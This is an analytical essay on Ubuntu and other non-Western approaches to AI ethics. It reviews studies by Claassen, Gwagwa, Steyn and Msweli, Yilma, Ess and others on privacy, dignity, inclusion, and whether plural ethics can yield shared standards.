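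Wareham concludes that even on this apparently human-centred account, AI "could in principle be persons with the highest moral status". Wareham does not try to show that any such AI exists or ever will, and applies Metz's account without defending it. Friedman's claim about current robots is compatible with this conclusion. But if an AI became capable of solidarity, Friedman's second premise would lose its best support. Wareham also suggests that welcoming such beings might then be a condition of our own personhood in the perfectionist sense.

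### Claassen's focus groups

In her research within ESDiT, Kristy Claassen asked people who practise Ubuntu what they thought of AI. She defended her dissertation, *Being Human*, at the University of Twente in April 2026. *PhD Defence Kristy Claassen* (University of Twente, 2026) contains her summary of the dissertation's seven chapters.

The first three develop an "Ubuntu heuristic", a guide to what to look for when assessing a technology. Claassen had already sketched an Ubuntu framework for technology in a master's thesis, *Ubuntu in the Anthropocene* (2021). The dissertation connects Ubuntu with postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how technologies shape people's experience. Postphenomenologists often describe a relation between "I", a technology and the world. Claassen replaces "I" with "we", because people learn from others how to perceive and use technologies.

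A University of Twente news article presents her framework as an alternative to asking whether an AI system is fair. Its three questions are whether the technology helps people become more fully human, strengthens the communities through which they develop, and protects the diversity of cultures and languages. The answers may conflict. For example, a translation app could bring neighbours together but give them less reason to learn each other's languages, and the three questions alone are not enough to decide which effect matters more.

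For the empirical part, Claassen ran focus groups with Ubuntu-practising communities in South Africa. In an exercise she calls "AI Value-Mapping", participants identified the AI-related values they considered central, those they experienced as disrupted and those they thought were missing from current debate. She used an interpretative phenomenological approach, which examines how people make sense of their experience.

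Privacy and human dignity were central. Participants ranked dignity highest and said that it underlies all the other values. They thought that creativity, integrity and diversity were missing or neglected. One participant said, "Imagine that AI is getting rid of your identity." Claassen's summary does not list which values participants classified as disrupted. She then analyses privacy as a disrupted concept, but that is a philosophical argument, and participants may not have classified it that way.

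Neither the summary nor the news article reports how many people took part or how Claassen recruited them. Focus groups can reveal concerns that a researcher had not thought of and how people explain and negotiate them in conversation, but not how common those concerns are among South Africans. Confident speakers may also sway the rest. Without a comparison group, focus groups can't show that the answers come from Ubuntu, since Dutch illustrators might well mention creativity too.

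### Privacy, dignity and generative AI

Claassen's privacy chapter argues that the dominant frameworks overlook relational understandings of privacy, which are rooted in duties and communal wellbeing. For example, someone might paste their family's group chat into a chatbot to get advice about a quarrel. An analysis that looked only at their control over their own data might find nothing wrong, but on a relational view they may have failed in a duty to their relatives.

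Claassen's participants treated privacy as central, which counts against an older view that the need for privacy was largely absent in Africa, especially given communal ideas such as Ubuntu. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* attributes that view to scholars who took European or American concepts as their reference point. Before Claassen's study, *'I Am Datafied Because We Are Datafied'* had already used Ubuntu's conception of the self to rethink privacy. An appeal to communal wellbeing needs limits, because a family might invoke it to demand that a daughter hand over her phone.

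Claassen uses the privacy case to develop a theory of "intercultural conceptual disruption". She argues that existing theories of conceptual disruption should recognise a factual claim, that the disruption of a concept depends on relations between cultures, including whose version of the concept dominates. She also makes the moral claim that some dominant versions should lose their privileged position, calling for the "decentering or decolonisation" of certain value concepts from the "minority world", the richer countries where a minority of humanity lives. Showing that AI has changed what privacy means to a community would require knowing what it meant there before, and participants in a focus group held after AI arrived can report this only from memory.

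Claassen's chapter on dignity argues that generative AI endangers people's ability to attain personhood, which she regards as the basis of human dignity. The Twente article attributes this danger to "flattening". Developers train large language models overwhelmingly on English text, so the models mostly reproduce the ideas of one tradition. If people become persons through their community, culture and language, a technology that makes cultures more alike damages that process. Claassen proposes AI that understands the cultures it serves, such as the models the South African company Lelapa AI builds for African languages.

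Flattening is a different danger from Friedman's, in which Chuck loses human company. It could harm even people who talk to their families every day, if they all came to speak and think in the same borrowed way. The skew in the training data makes this plausible, but it is not evidence that people who use the models are losing their languages or ways of thinking. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find that out.

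Another difficulty is that if dignity is based on a personhood that people must attain, those who have attained less of it would seem to have less dignity, which is hard to reconcile with equal rights. Claassen could avoid this by basing dignity on the capacity to become a person, much as Metz bases moral status on the capacity for harmonious relationships. Generative AI would then threaten the development of that capacity without reducing people's dignity.

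### Africa's inclusion in AI

In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) use Ubuntu to criticise how the benefits of AI and the power to set its rules are shared. They argue that earlier industrial revolutions exploited sub-Saharan Africa without benefiting it, and that AI could repeat the pattern. Congolese cobalt goes into computer hardware and African data helps train algorithms, but Africans have little influence over the results. Some people appear in no database, while others are recorded but have too little money to interest the companies that hold the data.

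Gwagwa and his co-authors would keep existing AI principles and think Ubuntu can guide how they are applied. They cite a review that found guidelines around the world converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differing over what these mean and how to apply them. Their clearest example is autonomy. Western guidelines usually protect an individual's choice from interference, while on the relational view they take from the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, a community helps its members use their abilities and social ties to choose well.

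They ask those who govern AI to do several things:

- ask Africans how and on what terms they want to be included, and let them define inclusion for themselves;
- add guidance to principles of justice on how to include populations whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions;
- acknowledge historical injustice, as Canada has done with its First Nations;
- support African countries in defining their own values and adapting global initiatives to them.

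These demands concern who takes part and who benefits, but they remain general. The article does not propose a formula for sharing revenue, a body with voting rights or a test that an AI system must pass. Gwagwa and colleagues say that communitarianism can be a virtue, a procedure and an outcome, but they don't describe the procedure. They also concede that relational ethics is not unique to Africa and that Ubuntu resembles the golden rule, so part of the benefit they expect from using it is symbolic. Someone who had never heard of Ubuntu could make most of these demands on grounds of fairness. This generality helps explain why Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) asks what invoking Ubuntu accomplishes.

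The article also presents Ubuntu as a "universal African value" and blames a divisive neoliberal agenda for the insistence that Africa is not homogeneous. Yet participants at a workshop in Ghana, one of the meetings the article draws on, wanted regulations to reflect the values of each cultural and religious context. Gwagwa explored the question of unity further in a 2024 dissertation, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World*, published in 4TU.Ethics' *Simon Stevin Series in the Ethics of Technology*. The obstacle to common AI rules is partly institutional. The 2022 article notes that the African Union has no effective way of making them, so each country would have to decide for itself what Ubuntu requires.

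## Where the approach is disputed

Most critics of this work accept that Western concepts dominate the ethics of technology. But they doubt that Confucian or Ubuntu thought represents the people it is attributed to, that it changes anyone's conclusions, or that an ethics drawn from many sources can produce rules for everyone.

### Does a tradition speak for a people?

When philosophers call Ubuntu an African ethic, they may mean that Africans developed it or that Africans today live by it. Steyn and Msweli (2026), in *Is Ubuntu distinctly African?*, tested the second claim with the World Values Survey, an international poll about people's beliefs. They chose 19 items from its 2017–2022 wave, none of them about AI, as proxies for empathy, respect, community, generosity and harmony. They compared the answers of more than 3,000 people in Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe with those of more than 6,000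 in Australia, Britain and the United States.

They ignored small differences, meaning those under about ten percentage points or, for scaled answers, under 0.2 standard deviations. The results were mixed:

- *Ubuntu-aligned answers more common in the African countries (five items):* giving citizens priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce, seeing work as a duty to society, wanting greater respect for authority, trusting one's neighbourhood, and thinking that a democracy should make incomes equal.
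- *Less common (eight items):* teaching children tolerance and respect, teaching them unselfishness, confidence in the government, believing that immigration gives people from poor countries a better life, rejecting theft, rejecting tax cheating, donating to a group or campaign, and regarding women's equal rights as essential to democracy.

The abstract reports no meaningful difference on the other six, but the results table lists only 18 items, with no difference on five.

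Several of these items are poor measures of Ubuntu. The largest percentage gap is in donations, which 47.6% of Anglo respondents and 16.9% of African respondents had made. Richer people can more easily donate to campaigns, and someone who pays a nephew's school fees would not count as a donor. The only item on empathy is about the effects of immigration on the respondent's own country, but a Kenyan who doubts that migrants prosper in Kenya may still care about them.

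Some of the errors favour Ubuntu, however. The largest standardised difference (0.85) is on jobs, where Steyn and Msweli count a preference for citizens as a sign of community. Ubuntu's defenders usually count hospitality as one of its values, so one could just as well score this answer the other way, which would make the African results look worse.

South Africa did not take part in that wave of the survey, although Ubuntu's central maxim is a Nguni proverb and much of the philosophy comes from there. Zimbabwe is the only southern African country in the sample, and its answers often differ from those of the other two. For example, 72.7% of Zimbabweans thought it especially important to teach children tolerance and respect, compared with 54.4% of Kenyans and 69.4% of Americans. Zimbabweans were also more likely than Americans to say that immigration gives people from poor countries a better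 life. Both items count against Africa only because the study compares group averages.

Steyn and Msweli conclude that Ubuntu seems to work more as a "symbolic or aspirational identity marker" than as a philosophy people live by. This conclusion is less well supported than their warning that calling Ubuntu "less prevalent" in Africa risks misrepresenting it, and that their proxies for Ubuntu may measure a general concern for others.

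Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, raises a similar doubt based on official documents. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not. Yilma also examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only African countries that had published one in English. Only Benin's reflects Ubuntu, and only indirectly, through terms such as "people", "planet", "peace" and "solidarity". Even these terms may not come from Ubuntu, since the first three are also headings in the United Nations' 2030 development agenda. But a government strategy mainly reflects the thinking of officials and their advisers. Yilma notes that Ghana wrote its strategy with Smart Africa, a continental body whose own AI blueprint doesn't address ethics.

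Defenders of Ubuntu can reply that an ideal may be sound even if few people live up to it. A survey showing that few Germans follow Kant's ethics would not be a reason to reject it, and Friedman's argument about humanoid robots doesn't depend on southern Africans being unusually generous. This is a good reply for anyone who offers Ubuntu simply as a moral theory. It does not help someone who claims that a technology disrupts a community's concepts, because a technology can only disrupt concepts that people already hold. It also does not help someone who presents Ubuntu as what Africans want from AI policy.

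Ubuntu's own philosophers also disagree about the status of the individual and about whether future people or objects matter morally. Some African philosophers think Ubuntu explains very little about African life. De Vries (2024), in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, objects to scholars presenting it as settled and universally African. De Vries suggests drawing on other African ideas too, such as the anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh's theory of "incompleteness", according to which people and their knowledge are always unfinished and depend on encounters with others.

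Ziliotti (2024), in *Breaking the Mold*, denies that any single tradition could represent most contemporary non-Western societies. Western concepts such as democracy now underlie these societies' institutions, so political theorists can't ignore those concepts or rely only on premodern thought, which was not made for such institutions. But the concepts took on new meanings as they mixed with local practices, so Western theory alone doesn't fit either. She draws on the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who calls European thought "both indispensable and inadequate" for understanding India. South Korea is another example, since it has liberal democratic institutions and Confucian habits still shape people's lives there. Ziliotti proposes "normative hybridity", which means building theories from both Western and local sources.

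The philosopher Stephen Angle's Confucian argument for democratic participation shows how this can work. In ancient Confucianism, the people collectively revealed whether Heaven approved of the ruler, as a thermometer reveals the temperature, but had no right to take part in politics. Angle draws on the Neo-Confucians, who identified Heaven with "coherence", the way all things fit together. If coherence becomes visible only through many people's different perspectives, then citizens need to take part in politics.

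Some Indigenous theorists would see this as a polite name for assimilation. Ziliotti accepts this suspicion as reasonable where peoples are still fighting for land and self-determination. She thinks it is less justified in India or East Asia, where states are sovereign and local scholars are the leading experts. Her proposal is about political theory, and this answer would need more work for AI, because a sovereign state may still depend on models that foreign companies train.

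Hybridity fits the mixed survey results, but it would fit almost any results, so these hardly confirm it. The method also needs better evidence about which elements already have a strong bearing on a society's public life, since Ziliotti says that a theory should rest on those.

Steyn and Msweli recommend that future studies use questionnaires developed specifically for Ubuntu. A convincing study would include South Africa and, importantly, check that the questions measure the same thing in each country. In *Intercultural Ethics for Digital Well-Being*, Dennis and Clancy (2022) describe research in more than 60 countries on two happiness scales, one from the United States and one from Japan. Neither was very reliable in Africa or the Middle East.

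### Does it change the verdict or only the vocabulary?

In the essay *Beyond a buzzword*, Afrika Techno Policy criticises a pattern in writing on Ubuntu and AI. An author describes a problem such as bias or the extraction of African data, introduces Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and lists values such as care, solidarity and harmony. The discussion stops there, without showing how Ubuntu would lead to a different decision than familiar ideas like fairness or sustainability would.

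Yilma argues that Ubuntu is too generic to guide design, since a developer told that "a person is a person through others" would not know what to build. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a good example. It includes "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" among its values, and according to Yilma, a member of the drafting group said that this was meant to incorporate Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. A phrase that can cover all three traditions can't draw much on what is distinctive in any of them.

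Critics who object that Ubuntu doesn't tell developers what to build are holding it to a higher standard than its rivals. Fairness, for example, doesn't tell developers what to build until someone chooses a way to measure it. Philosophers can also make Ubuntu more exact, as Metz does with his two capacities for harmonious relationships. The objection is more justified against proposals that state only general values, including much of what Gwagwa and colleagues ask for.

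Afrika Techno Policy makes an exception for work on privacy and consent. Under the usual model, a person's consent makes it legitimate to collect their data, even though the data may reveal something about others. If 900 of a village's 1,000 residents let a health company use their records, for example, the company's model might then predict illnesses among the 100 who refused. This would be acceptable under a rule based only on consent, because the company had permission for every record it used. On a relational view, the village should have had a say in what the company could infer and who would benefit. Some authors therefore propose a "data commons", in which a community governs data as a shared resource instead of selling it.

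The verdict does change in this case, but Ubuntu may not be the reason. Afrika Techno Policy credits relational approaches "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and mentions feminist ethics as another. A Western care ethicist could object to the health company on much the same grounds. John Dewey's work raises the same difficulty for the Confucian view of social media.

Giving power to a community also raises the question of who holds it. According to Afrika Techno Policy, Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue in *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* (2025) that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women, and they use African feminist ethics to revise Ubuntu. Their practical concern is the mines and electronic waste sites linked to AI, which often displace or harm rural women who farm and care for others. Debates about sustainable AI tend to ignore these women.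 Mensah and van Wynsberghe want those responsible to answer for this damage and repair it. *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, which discusses this paper and others, similarly emphasises how people do the work and who is accountable more than tools or principles.

De Vries reports that women theorists in Africa also warn that an emphasis on community has helped to preserve a conservative patriarchy. The warning applies to the data commons. If male elders decide for the village, a woman who could previously refuse to share her records may lose that right. The data commons is the change that makes Ubuntu more than a vocabulary, but it is also the change that most needs the feminist correction. Defenders can answer that a community that silences its women doesn't practise Ubuntu properly. This is plausible, since the maxim makes no exception for women, but people then have to argue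 about what Ubuntu requires before they can apply it.

A second paper by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, also described by Afrika Techno Policy, concerns "ethical dumping", in which companies place data extraction and digital waste sites in African countries because regulation there is weak. Mensah and van Wynsberghe see this as a breach of solidarity, whereas the usual criticism is that safeguards or consent are lacking. They also treat environmental harm as damage to a spiritual order that includes ancestors and future generations. Almost everyone would condemn dumping toxic waste on people who never agreed to it, so in ordinary cases the two views differ only in their reasons. But if a poor town signed a fair and fully informed contract to take the waste, someone concerned only with consent would have to allow it, while Mensah and van Wynsberghe could still object on behalf of the town's descendants.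 Afrika Techno Policy finds the argument forceful but short on detail about how it would change laws or institutions.

One could test the buzzword charge by having three groups of ethicists judge the same AI cases, one using standard principles, one Western care ethics and one Ubuntu. Readers would then compare the judgments without knowing which group wrote them. If the Ubuntu group's decisions differed from those of the standard-principles group but matched those of the care ethics group, the benefit would come from relational ethics in general. Even then, Ubuntu might be worth using, because people may be more willing to accept a rule when the reasons for it come from their own tradition.

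### Can plural ethics yield shared standards?

Suppose a company offers the same chatbot in Germany, Thailand and Kenya. The chatbot stores past conversations, and its privacy rule gives control of the history to whoever registered the account. A teenage girl uses her brother's phone to ask about pregnancy, and he reads what she wrote.

The company's rule assumes that each phone has one user. Dennis and Clancy, whose work ESDiT partly funded, find the same assumption in the tools Google introduced in 2018 to help people limit their phone use. People in marginalised communities often share a device, both to save money and because sharing is a social custom. Dennis and Clancy call this kind of mistake "homogenisation". The opposite danger is "Balkanisation", in which deference to local culture excuses bad conduct. For instance, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu said that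 worries about privacy were alien to Chinese consumers, and Chinese internet users swiftly rebuked him.

A relativist would decide the girl's case by each country's customs. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, objects that relativists contradict themselves when they demand tolerance from everyone while denying that any norm holds for everyone. Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, objects that a consistent relativist must also tolerate imperialism and racism. A relativist could escape the contradiction by dropping the demand for tolerance, but would then have no argument to offer the brother.

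Ess proposes a pluralism in which cultures follow one shared norm through different practices. The model is Aristotle's remark about the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health, so the meanings differ but both refer to health. Similarly, privacy in Germany and the United States is mainly a right of individuals, while in China and Thailand it mainly protects the family or group. The company could therefore give German users individual control and let Thai families keep a shared history that outsiders can't see.

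That would protect the girl from strangers but not from her brother. Ess relies on *phronesis*, or practical judgment, to decide whether a local practice is a version of the shared norm. Pak-Hang Wong has objected that this leaves room to excuse clear wrongs and cannot resolve conflicts. Ess accepts that people will make mistakes, but replies that good judgment should help correct them and that pluralism is only one of several tools. When someone must take a stand, Ess starts from human freedom and basic rights. Ess would therefore probably side with the girl on the basis of those rights rather than pluralism.

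Dennis and Clancy would begin with what happened to the girl, because they prefer a "bottom-up" method that starts from cases and works out principles afterwards. People may disagree about who was to blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, for example, but nobody denies that something went wrong. If Germans, Thais and Kenyans all thought that something had gone wrong in the girl's case too, they could work out what privacy means on a shared phone, perhaps a separate locked history for each user. But Challenger is an unusually easy case, and the girl's father might say that nothing went wrong in hers. Dennis and Clancy add that cultural values must not "ride roughshod over human rights", which would answer him, but this principle comes from outside the case.

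Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, would object that the company wrote a rule first and considered other cultures later. Younas rejects relativism, which treats cultures as closed moral systems, and mere inclusion, which fits them into a scheme that someone else designed. In "cultural co-genesis", people from different traditions create the values together from the start. Germans, Thais and Kenyans might arrive at a rule that none of them had proposed, such as a duty to protect relatives whom a user discusses with the chatbot.

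Younas cites a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world as evidence that this already happens, since they converge on themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy. But convergence could also come from copying. Yilma found that Mauritius used mainly Western policies as benchmarks for its strategy, and that Egypt's AI charter offers an "interpretation" of guidelines from UNESCO, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The UNESCO recommendation better supports Younas's argument, since six of the 24 experts who drafted it came from Africa. Drafting records would help settle the question by showing who proposed each principle and whether anyone's objections changed it.

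In *Designing for Whom?*, a guest essay for 4TU.Ethics, Hamm (2025) rejects the search for a common rule and criticises "one-world" ethics, which treats modern Western categories as the norm and all others as local variations. Consultation can do the same when it makes communities restate their concerns in terms that designers already understand. Hamm would ask why a company should store a family's conversations at all, and thinks the most ethical choice is sometimes "to not build". This option is an advantage over the proposals of Ess and of Dennis and Clancy, which give the people affected no way to refuse the product.

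However, refusing the chatbot may leave the girl with nowhere to ask her question, and the people who refuse it on the community's behalf may be her father and his friends. Hamm also wants designers everywhere to support communities in designing from their own worlds, so even this position relies on at least one shared norm.

Evidence on how far people's judgments follow national lines would help all four proposals. Ess cites two reasons to doubt that they do. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom observes that Thai attitudes to privacy are moving closer to Western ones, as younger people especially want a more equal society. Rockwell Clancy notes that the values of people in mainland China are closer to those of Zimbabweans than to those of people in Hong Kong or Singapore. Researchers could describe the girl's case to people in all three countries and compare the answers by age and sex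 as well as nationality. If Thai teenagers agreed with German teenagers more than with their own grandparents, a special rule for Thailand would suit the grandparents but not the teenagers.

Such a study still could not show whether the brother was entitled to read her messages. Most people in a country might approve of what he did, but as Dennis and Clancy point out, people preferring something doesn't mean they should.
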